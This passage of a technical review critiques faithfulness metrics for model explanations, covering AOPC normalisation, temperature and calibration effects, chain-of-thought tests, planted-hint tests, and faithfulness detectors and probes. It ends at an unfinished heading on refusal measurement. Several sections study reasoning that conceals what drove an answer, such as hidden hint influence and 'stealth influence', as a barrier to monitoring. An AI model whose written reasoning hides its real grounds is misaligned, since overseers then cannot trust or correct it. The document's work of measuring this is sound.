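Comparing AOPC between models, such as a pruned model and its original, is problematic even when their confidence is equal. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two toy models that add up four weighted inputs. Both models output 1.0 when all inputs are present, and their weights are a perfectly faithful attribution. Maistro and Ruotsalo, who co-wrote that paper, later worked on the pruning study, which reports unnormalised scores.

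| Toy model | Weights | Total drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher only because it depends mostly on one input, so its output falls sooner. The way a model combines its inputs also affects the score. If either of two words is enough for an answer, deleting only one has no effect, but if both are required, deleting one removes the whole effect. In a second pair of toy models, this difference made the best achievable score 0.60 for one and 0.925 for the other.

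Edin and colleagues then tried every possible deletion order on 339 short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp to find the highest and lowest scores an attribution could reach. The highest score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC between models, some of them to argue that a new training method made models easier to explain.

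Their correction rescales each score between the two limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's equation subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as the method requires. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so the paper approximates the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on one high-end processor.

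Normalising changed the rankings of models far more than the rankings of attribution methods within a model. On news articles, the rank correlation between models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising was only 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.90 for attribution methods. On the longer Yelp reviews, they were 0.87 and 0.97. Even after normalising, the best attribution method scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another, which suggests that some models really are harder to explain with current methods.

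### Whether normalising removes a temperature change

An older correction compares the drop with what happens when the evaluator removes the whole input. Carton and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, give the formulas. As long as the drops are positive, normalised comprehensiveness simplifies to

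[p(x) − p(x without R)] / [p(x) − p(blank input)]

The correction's denominator shrinks when the model is less confident, but neither this correction nor the min-max correction exactly cancels a confidence shift. Both subtract and divide probabilities after softmax has already transformed the logits nonlinearly.

Suppose three words contribute 2.5, 1 and 0.5 to a two-class model's margin of 4, and the margin on a blank input is zero. An attribution correctly ranks the weakest word last but wrongly ranks the word that contributes 1 above the word that contributes 2.5. Deleting the words in that order lowers the margin to 3, then 0.5, then 0.

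| Temperature | AOPC | Carton normalisation | Min-max normalisation | Min-max on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.413 | 0.980 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.514 | 0.854 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.254 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.161 | 0.696 | 0.629 | 0.625 |

As the temperature rises, the Carton score goes up and the min-max score goes down, even though the model and the attribution stay the same. At T = 0.25, the min-max score makes a faulty ranking look nearly perfect. The model is so confident that its probability stays close to 1 until the second deletion, so the mistake in the first step barely affects the score.

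Both corrections become stable at high temperatures, where softmax is nearly linear. They fail most at low temperatures, which correspond to overconfident models. Applying the min-max formula to log-odds removes a shared temperature in the two-class case, because T divides every term and cancels. It also removes a constant added to every margin, but it does not help if the temperature differs between intact and shortened inputs.

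The normalisations are still useful for the problem Edin and colleagues identified, that models differ in how many words they rely on. No rescaling of logits would correct for that difference.

### Calibrating the model before explaining it

If scores depend on temperature, one could look for the right temperature and use it everywhere. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, recommend calibrating a model before explaining it. They used a deletion test on image classifiers, replacing the most important pixels with blurred patches and measuring the area under the probability curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. They divided each curve by its starting value so that all curves began at one.

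Calibration barely affected the methods that use a model's internal gradients. It helped most with Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest mask that lowers the probability of the predicted class. This method was tested at a range of fixed temperatures on the networks VGG16 and ResNet32, using the CIFAR-100 image dataset. The deletion area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network, and grew when the network was overconfident or underconfident.

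Part of that U-shape could come from arithmetic. Take a fixed deletion that lowers a two-class margin from 4 to 1, and divide the probability afterwards by the probability before:

| Temperature | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining share of the probability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

This curve also has a minimum in the middle, although the explanation never changed. The arithmetic doesn't account for why the minimum fell at the calibrated temperature for both networks. That coincidence is the more interesting result, but two networks on one dataset are weak evidence that it holds more generally.

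The explanations themselves probably changed too. Meaningful Perturbation balances the probability against fixed penalties for large or ragged masks, so when the probability is stuck near 1, the penalties dominate the search. The masks from calibrated models were visibly smoother and changed less when the researchers added slight noise to an image. Scafarto and colleagues also found that random masks gave similar curves before and after calibration, which is evidence against a large measurement bias. Scoring the masks from every temperature at one common temperature would separate the two effects more directly.

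Scafarto and colleagues argue that a good explanation method should react to calibration, because it should reflect the model's uncertainty. This conflicts with the premise that rescaling leaves faithfulness unchanged. Temperature is irrelevant if the explanation is meant to show why the model chose a label, but it matters if the explanation is meant to show why the model gave a probability of 0.98 and not 0.70. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness, as researchers usually define it, leaves such choices open, and that they have to be settled by the explanation's intended use. A developer looking for a spurious cue behind a wrong label needs to know why the model chose that label, and for that purpose a gain in measured faithfulness produced by rescaling alone is not a real improvement.

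### A separate temperature for each amount of deletion

Ordinary temperature scaling uses intact inputs, but deletion scores also need probabilities for damaged ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that temperature scaling can make those probabilities worse. For a vision-transformer image classifier, it raised the largest calibration error over all levels of deletion from 0.262 to 0.306. These figures are based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so they are not comparable with an ECE.

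Their theory concerns the predictive power of a set of features S, which is how much a model's average cross-entropy loss falls when it sees S compared with when it sees nothing. They prove that

v(S) = KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S, Y) − CE(f_S)

The first term is the baseline bias, the distance between the true class frequencies and the model's output when every feature is missing. The second is the information that the model's output on S carries about the true label Y. The third is the calibration error on inputs that contain only S.

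The result follows from splitting the average loss on S into the uncertainty in the labels, minus the information in the output, plus the calibration error. With no input, the output is the same for every case and so carries no information, which makes the loss equal to the uncertainty in the labels plus the baseline bias. When one loss is subtracted from the other, the uncertainty in the labels cancels, leaving terms for the information in the output, the calibration error and the baseline bias.

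Suppose two classes are equally common, and a model that sees only three words of each message is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. On a blank input it gives 0.5, so there is no baseline bias. The information is 0.193 and the calibration error is 0.429, so the predictive power is −0.236. The words look worse than useless, even though the model is usually right when it sees them. If the model gave 0.80 instead, the calibration error would be zero and the predictive power would be 0.193. Changing the temperature can change the baseline bias and the calibration error, but not the information, because the rescaling is reversible.

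The theorem is about the model's loss on true labels, averaged over a dataset. Its decomposition doesn't directly apply to comprehensiveness, which measures a drop in the probability of the model's own answer, right or wrong. A second theorem covers explanations of single predictions, but its guarantee is too loose to use. With 95% probability, it limits the average squared error of an explanation to twice the largest calibration error plus 4.9. The average squared error can't exceed 4 anyway for Shapley values of a probability, a common kind of attribution that averages each feature's effect over all orders of adding features.

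In practice, ReCalX divides inputs into ten groups by the share of features missing and fits one temperature to each group, using a few hundred labelled examples with features deleted at random. In their first paper, Decker and colleagues reported that this cut the maximum calibration error of three image classifiers, by 96% for DenseNet, 95% for a vision transformer and 85% for SigLIP. The later paper added models for tabular data, where the cuts ranged from 7% to 92%.

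The method optimises for lower calibration error, so a lower error can't by itself show that explanations improved. The best evidence comes from a test in which Decker and colleagues removed the features that an explanation ranked highest, retrained the model without them, and measured how much worse it became. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with rankings from the recalibrated model and by 24% with the original rankings. Retraining avoids judging a model on inputs with missing features. But it measures which features contain useful information, and the model being explained may have ignored some of them. The first paper's other tests, which measure agreement with human attention and with the object's location in the image, have a similar weakness, since a model can reach its answer from the background.

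Fitting separate temperatures can also give a positive comprehensiveness score to words the model did not use. Suppose an evaluator deletes half the words of a message and the model used none of them, so the margin stays at 4. If the fitted temperature is 1 for intact messages and 2 for half-empty ones, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88 and the deleted words score 0.10. The 0.88 may be a fair estimate of how often the model is right on half-empty messages, but the drop comes entirely from the change in temperature and is not evidence that the model relied on the deleted words. Explanations compared at the same level of deletion all get the same temperature, so the problem arises mainly when evaluators interpret the size of a score or average scores across levels.

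### Unfamiliar inputs

An alternative explanation for odd faithfulness scores is that text with missing words differs from the model's training data. The model's output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because particular words are missing. The pruning study may be especially prone to this problem because it calculated importance for words in the task prompt as well as the text, so a deletion could remove part of the instructions.

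Unfamiliar inputs are one cause of confidence shifts, so the two problems overlap. In the later ReCalX paper, Decker and colleagues blurred pixels instead of blanking them out, and the maximum calibration error before any correction fell from 0.262 to 0.037 for the vision transformer and from 0.377 to 0.071 for DenseNet. Blurred images look more like ordinary photographs, although they also keep more information. For ResNet50, the error stayed at about 0.42 either way, so blurring doesn't always help.

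If unfamiliar inputs only make a model overconfident or underconfident, using a separate temperature for each level of deletion can compensate. Temperature scaling can't compensate if those inputs push the model towards a different answer, because it never changes the top class.

Zhao and Aletras tried to avoid the damage by deleting words only partially. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and their method sets some of those numbers, chosen at random, to zero. Words that the attribution ranks as more important lose a larger share of their numbers when measuring comprehensiveness and a smaller share when measuring sufficiency. They judged each score by how often it rated a real attribution above a random one. Partial deletion raised this figure from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The improvement is consistent with damaged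 inputs distorting the usual scores, but chance would give 0.5, so sufficiency remained below chance and comprehensiveness was only slightly above it. Ties may account for some of the low figures, because the formulas turn every negative drop into zero and a tie counts as a failure.

An easier control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen words. If pruning changes the drop for random words as much as the drop for marked words, the pruned model has probably become more sensitive to damage in general, or its confidence has shifted. If only the drop for marked words changes, there is stronger evidence that pruning changed what the model relies on. The comparison should use log-odds, since equal changes in the margin can produce unequal changes in probability.

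Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even when a model is perfectly calibrated and has no trouble with missing words. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four on/off inputs. One explanation gets a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and another gets 0.70 and 0.95. The first is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Both scores come from the same model at the same temperature, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show that confidence has distorted either one.

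## Faithfulness of written reasoning measured by changed answers

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal the bias or the plan to cheat behind a bad answer only if the reasoning is faithful. As with attributions, researchers have no record of what produced the answer, so they change something and see what happens. Most of their tests count changed answers instead of measuring drops in probability. A shared temperature never changes the top answer, so it doesn't distort these counts as it does deletion scores. However, the counts still depend on how far the original answer was ahead of its rivals, because a larger lead is harder to overturn.

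### The same question with and without reasoning

Lanham and colleagues introduced a simple test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). A model answers each multiple-choice question twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once straight away. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, write the score as

unfaithfulness = (1/N) · Σ 1[answer without reasoning = answer with reasoning]

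Here N is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If they match on 80 of 100 questions, unfaithfulness is 80%. Lanham and colleagues argue that a model that gives the same answer with or without the reasoning didn't need it, and that the reasoning may then justify an answer the model had already reached. They had also tried cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes into it. The simpler test predicted those results well and took less compute, so they used it instead when comparing models of different sizes.

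The score registers the reasoning's influence only when that influence overturns an answer. Take three questions with two options each, and let the margin be the logit lead of the answer that the model gives without reasoning:

| Question | Margin without reasoning | Margin with reasoning | Probability of the first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 0.98, then 0.73 | Same answer |
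| Second | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62, then 0.38 | Changed answer |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 0.73, then 0.99 | Same answer |

The reasoning moved the margin by 3 on the first question, 1 on the second and 4 on the third. The test counts only the second as a sign of faithfulness, because only that answer changed. On the first question, the model was too sure of its answer for the reasoning to overturn it. On the third, the reasoning supported the model's answer, so it couldn't change that answer however much the model relied on it. If the model gives the same answer with and without the reasoning, the reasoning wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it.

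Dividing all these margins by a shared temperature would not change the result unless the evaluator samples the answers. Suppose the reasoning has no effect and the margin is 1 in both runs. Two sampled answers then match 79% of the time at T = 0.5, 61% at T = 1 and 53% at T = 2. Flatter probabilities would make the answers differ more often, so the model would look more faithful even though its reasoning has no effect.

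### Accuracy and a preference for one letter

Lanham and colleagues tested a family of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Unfaithfulness fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and rose again above that size. They concluded that a model's reasoning is faithful only if the model is capable enough to use it on a task, but not so capable that it can answer without it.

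Bentham and colleagues repeated the test on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with three families of open models. They found a similar V-shape in the Pythia family, with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In the Llama 2 family, unfaithfulness tended to rise with size from the smallest model, which has 7 billion. (The results for their third family, FLAN-T5, deserve less weight, because the published tables give three models of very different sizes identical figures on one benchmark.)

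The left side of the V had little to do with reasoning. The smallest Pythia model chose the same letter almost every time. It scored 100% without reasoning on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose correct option was always A in the version tested. Shuffling the options lowered its accuracy to 26%.

They then gave the options in a different order in the two runs, so that a model with a favourite letter would no longer pick the same answer twice. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the results were as follows:

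| Model | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 24.6%, 24.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 56.6%, 56.1% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 62.4%, 63.1% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78.3%, 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

The accuracy figures are for the same-order runs. When the options are reordered, the smallest model scores as the most faithful of the four instead of the least. This is no more believable, since the model still answers at chance level. The comparison also changes both the order of the options and the presence of reasoning, so Bentham and colleagues preferred a different correction.

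The normalised score divides the original one by the share of questions on which the model, answering twice without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The divisor is 1 for a model that always picks A. A model that chooses among four options by their content picks the same letter about a quarter of the time, so an original same-answer rate of 77% becomes roughly 3.1, which is no longer a percentage. Because the divisor is never above 1, the formula as printed can't lower any score, and small models score low only relative to capable ones.

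Before normalisation, unfaithfulness had almost no linear relation to accuracy. The R², which is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, was 0.025. It was 0.740 after normalisation and 0.862 with reordered options. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so strongly correlated with accuracy is very informative about faithfulness.

Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly without reasoning and a share b correctly with it, it must answer at least a share a + b − 1 correctly both times. Its answers to those questions don't change, so they count towards its unfaithfulness score. A model with 95% accuracy in both runs therefore scores at least 90% unfaithful, whatever role its reasoning plays. The normalised score is also linked to accuracy through its divisor, since models that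 follow the content of the options tend to be more accurate.

All of this evidence concerns accuracy, which is different from confidence. Bentham and colleagues compared the score with how often models were right, but a model can assign a probability of only 0.4 to a right answer or 0.99 to a wrong one. The smallest Pythia model's answers matched 99.8% of the time, yet it may not have been confident, because a slight lead for one letter on every question would be enough to produce that figure. To test the role of confidence, an evaluator would group questions by the probability the model assigns to its answer without reasoning, then check whether the same-answer rate rises with that probability among questions the model gets right.

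Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They forced a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events to answer with an empty reasoning section. Its forced answer matched the answer it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of test questions. Its stated confidence, the probability it wrote next to its answer, was also nearly the same with and without reasoning. However, the token probability of the leading answer rose after reasoning on 67% of questions. At least a third of the questions must belong to both 67% groups, so the reasoning strengthened many answers that Lanham's test would count as unaffected.

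That doesn't make the reasoning a good guide to how the model chose its answer. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. This model's reasoning seems mostly to elaborate on an answer already chosen.

### Using the whole shift in probability

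Measuring the change in probability instead of counting changed answers can register smaller influences. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) did this for a test that Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023. The original test inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, the word evidently mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation leaves out.

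Siegel and colleagues point out two weaknesses. An explanation that copies out the entire input mentions every word and so gets a perfect score. The test also treats a word that moves a probability from 49% to 51% as important, and one that moves it from 1% to 49% as irrelevant. Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures a word's impact by the total variation distance between the probabilities before and after the insertion:

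TVD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

With two classes, the distance is 0.02 for the shift from 49% to 51% and 0.48 for the shift from 1% to 49%. The CCT is the Pearson correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). It ranges from −1 to 1 and is about zero when explanations mention words regardless of their impact.

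They tested three Llama 2 models on three datasets, inserting random adjectives and adverbs and keeping the insertions that another model judged most natural. In one example, the text describes horses pulling a carriage and the model has to decide whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" produced a distance of 0.7, and the new explanation cited the horses' joy as the reason they weren't scrawny. The 70-billion-parameter model, explaining its answers after giving them, scored as follows:

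| Dataset | Answer-changing words left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Sentences that violate common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The original test ranks the explanations for ECQA as the most faithful, but the CCT ranks them as the least faithful. The CCT's ranking is more convincing because ECQA explanations repeat large parts of the question, so a word's appearance in an explanation is weak evidence that it affected the answer.

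The price of using probabilities is that temperature matters again, as it does for deletion scores. A correlation would stay the same if every distance changed by the same factor, but a temperature shrinks some distances and enlarges others. Suppose a two-class model receives four insertions and its explanations mention the first two:

| Insertion | Margin before and after | Mentioned | TVD, T = 0.5 | TVD, T = 1 | TVD, T = 2 | TVD, T = 4 |
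|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, then 2 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.222 | 0.195 |
| Second | 5, then 1 | Yes | 0.119 | 0.262 | 0.302 | 0.215 |
| Third | 0.5, then −0.5 | No | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Fourth | 3, then 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CCT** | | | **−0.44** | **0.32** | **0.89** | **0.97** |

The CCT ranges from clearly negative to almost perfect across the columns, even though the words, explanations and answers are the same in each. At low temperatures, the probability before each of the first two insertions is already close to 1, so their large effects nearly vanish. This example exaggerates the problem, and the CCT could vary much less over thousands of real insertions. But anyone comparing the CCT of two models, or of one model before and after fine-tuning, needs to check that a difference in confidence didn't cause the difference in scores. Changing a temperature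 shared by all inputs doesn't affect the number of changed answers, but counting them isn't a better measure here. Only the third insertion changes the answer, and two answers were nearly tied there, so the original test's score of 100% unfaithfulness in every column is based on that one close case.

The CCT in this example is 0.98 at every temperature when computed with log-odds instead of probabilities. But log-odds give great weight to changes with little practical effect. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 counts as much as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50. Siegel and colleagues chose the total variation distance partly because it gives little weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to change a classification. An evaluator who reports both versions can see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

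### Planted hints and questions near a tie

Other tests add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

Some of these switches have nothing to do with the hint. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability may choose differently on a second run of the same prompt. If its new answer happens to match the hint, the test wrongly counts the model as concealing the hint's influence, when there was none to report. Less confident models are near a tie on more questions, so their scores are more exposed to this error.

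Chen and colleagues corrected for it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by looking at switches to options that nobody hinted at. Let p be the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, q the share on which it moves to some other option without a hint, and n the number of options. The share of switches to the hint that the hint itself caused is then

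α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) · p)

Suppose each question has four options, and 20% of answers change to the hinted option while 10% change to one of the other two. Chance then accounts for about 5% per option, so α is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 30% of all switches to the hinted option, the corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%.

The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. When the top two answers are nearly tied, chance switches mostly go to the runner-up, so the estimate will be inaccurate if hints point to the runner-up unusually often. The correction also applies only to the average and can't identify which switches were accidental. Running the unchanged prompt several times gives a more direct estimate but takes more computation.

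Both methods leave a selection effect in place. A hint that shifts the margin by 1 overturns an answer that leads by 0.5 but not one that leads by 4. If training makes a model more confident relative to the effect of the hint, fewer answers switch, and the score after training rests on a smaller, different set of questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case as a "vanishing signal". Newer models are misled by planted cues less and less often, which leaves few cases on which to judge their reasoning.

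A strong hint can also change enough answers to leave plenty of cases for measuring faithfulness. Sarfati and colleagues added one fabricated, misleading news article to each of 489 forecasting questions. An 8-billion-parameter forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence on another 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%. This measure was lenient, because one citation in three runs counted as a mention. Among individual runs that followed the article, still only 3.8% did not mention it.

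### Control texts and borrowed explanations

Some tests change the model's weights instead of its prompt. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues proposed making a model unlearn a reasoning step by fine-tuning it to assign that step a low probability, then asking the question again. If the answer changes, the model presumably relied on something in that step.

Fine-tuning can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the step's content. Control tasks from 2026 had models unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text, and the scores were still substantial. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on a particular step. The controls don't show why this happens. Unlearning may flatten the model's probabilities and change answers that were nearly tied, or it may damage the model's knowledge more generally. In either case, the useful measure is the difference between the score for the real step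 and the score for a control text of the same length, unlearned to the same degree.

Mayne and colleagues used a similar control on explanations. Their measure starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related cases. A model might diagnose a patient and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the diagnosis for a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

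NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, using five predictor models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let a car continue straight because it avoids taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the genders of the pedestrians were swapped. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

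For the control, they replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. These borrowed explanations were nearly as useful:

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, borrowed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were better than other models' in every family, and they take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models produce 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of the NSG reflects what any capable model could say in support of the answer. The gap of two to four points depends on which model wrote the explanation.

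### Stated confidence and the quality of explanations

Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations helped predictors more on inputs where the model stated higher confidence, though they call these experiments initial. One possible reason is that models explain their answers better when their confidence is high, perhaps because a clear rule determines the answer. Another is that confident answers are easier to predict.

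The second reading has some support in their own data. A model that answers the same question differently from run to run can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanation is. They estimated this limit for two models by sampling many answers to each question and imagining a predictor that always knows the most common one:

| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Measured as a share of the highest |
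|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The two models look equally faithful at first, but inconsistency limits the gain each can reach, and Qwen reaches a larger share of its limit. If a model states lower confidence where it is inconsistent, its limit will also be lower there, so confidence will correlate with the gain even if the explanations are equally good everywhere. Both models remain far below their limits, so inconsistency can't explain most of the unfaithfulness.

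A confident explanation may also help predictors while conveying little about the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected too much change. On pairs where the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a new one in 17 to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor, and explanations roughly halved this error. An explanation that merely sounds certain could produce part of that improvement by suggesting that the answer will stay the same after small changes to the case. This helps to predict the model's behaviour but doesn't show which features led to the decision. Comparing confident and unconfident answers with the same measured consistency would help to separate the effect of sounding certain from the effect of the stated reasons.

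### Stated forecasts and an internal probe

Evidence that written reasoning leaves things out is stronger when a change to the prompt also affects something other than the answer. Sarfati and colleagues looked for such evidence by removing news articles one at a time from the prompts of their 8-billion-parameter forecaster. They compared 1,303 shortened prompts with the originals, averaging the stated probability over three runs of each. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, and subtracted the change that occurs between runs of the same prompt.

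Changes in the stated probability were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it does by chance. The paper calls it stealth influence when an article affects the forecast without detectably changing the reasoning.

A probe that estimates from the model's activations whether the forecast will turn out right, and so is a kind of confidence measure, gave a closer match. Over the 1,303 removals and 489 fabricated articles together, the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of these cases and in 78.5% of the 107 stealth cases. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe can act as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

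The figures 0.565 and 0.215 aren't directly comparable, since the first includes the fabricated articles and the second doesn't. Pooling two kinds of intervention can raise a correlation if one kind changes both quantities more than the other does. The measure of the reasoning is also crude because it compares words and character sequences. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" barely changes the result, although it reverses the argument.

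Chance variation in the forecasts is a more serious problem. The study corrects the reasoning measure for run-to-run changes but reports no such correction for the stated probabilities. If single forecasts vary from run to run with a standard deviation of just under 0.07, two averages of three forecasts will differ by more than 0.05 about 35% of the time even if the missing article had no effect, and 35% is also the share the study observed. The real variation may be smaller, but until someone measures it, an unknown number of the 107 stealth cases could be chance differences, in which the article had no effect for the reasoning to mention.

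The probe doesn't settle this, because it uses activations from the same runs that produce the stated probabilities. If the model is more confident in one run, the stated probability and the probe's output can rise together even if the article had no influence. The fixed cut-off of 0.05 also makes the result depend on confidence, since a move from 0.93 to 0.98 is more than six times as large in log-odds as a move from 0.50 to 0.55. Comparing pairs of runs with identical prompts in the existing data could answer the main question, by showing how often the forecast and the probe move together anyway.

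### Random seeds or distribution shift

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SIFT* that randomness might be a bigger problem than any systematic effect for faithfulness detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. They tested six detectors on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from 750 original problems. Some versions differed only in ways that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as a paraphrase or a translation, so a good detector should classify them the same way. The abstract attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and the rest to distribution shift.

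To separate the two, they trained four copies of each detector with different seeds and measured how often the copies disagreed about the same unaltered reasoning. They treated this rate as the part due to seeds, and the remaining changes in verdict as the part due to shift. Their results for each detector don't support the abstract:

| Detector's basis | Changed verdicts | Due to seeds | Due to shift | Seed share |
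|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a planted cue | 0.310 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.196 | 30% |
| Final-layer activations | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 30% |
| Behavioural and internal features | 0.270 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.282 | 0.232 | 0.050 | 82% |
| SIFT, the new detector | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 27% |

The figure of over 80% holds for one detector. For the other five, shift accounts for 70 to 73% of the changed verdicts. The seed share is exactly 30% for four detectors, which would be a strange coincidence if these were separate measurements.

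The separation method also has problems. The main text defines the rate of changed verdicts as how often one detector judges the original and the altered version differently. An appendix also counts cases where two copies of the detector disagree about the original. The subtraction works only with the appendix's definition, and only if the two kinds of disagreement almost never occur on the same piece of reasoning. Mohammad and colleagues report such an overlap in 0.03% of cases for the attention-based detector, but the expected figure would be about 1.2% (0.232 × 0.050) even if the two were unrelated. The true overlap should be higher still, because verdicts close to the threshold are prone to both kinds of disagreement.

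Two other results in the paper conflict with the split. When the team varied four sources of randomness separately, the sources' contributions for SIFT added up to 0.102, the detector's entire rate of changed verdicts, but the split attributes only 0.028 to seeds. Averaging four copies of the attention-based detector lowered its rate only from 0.282 to 0.241, and the drop should have been much larger if seeds caused 82% of the instability.

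Distribution shift had a large effect by a simpler measure. The detector based on edited reasoning had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar data and 0.57 on reasoning in another language, but it varied by only about 0.013 between seeds. Seeds add noise but are not a confound, so the paper's advice to train several copies of a detector is sensible.

Comparing two copies of a detector, A and B, would more cleanly separate the effect of altering the reasoning from the randomness of training. The first measure is how often A and B disagree about the same original reasoning, and the second is how often A's verdict on the original differs from B's verdict on the altered version. Training randomness affects both, so if the first is 20% and the second 26%, the alteration added six percentage points. Neither measure involves the confidence of the model that wrote the reasoning. Testing whether that confidence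 affects the verdicts would require recording the model's answer probabilities and checking whether verdicts change more often where those probabilities have moved.

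## Refusal likelihood and the refusals a user sees

A user who asks a chatbot for something dangerous either gets help or doesn't. Evaluators often score refusal from the probabilities the model assigns to words that would begin a refusal, without generating any answers. This method takes little compute and detects small changes, but the score then depends on the model's confidence as well as on which requests it refuses.

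### Four measures of refusal

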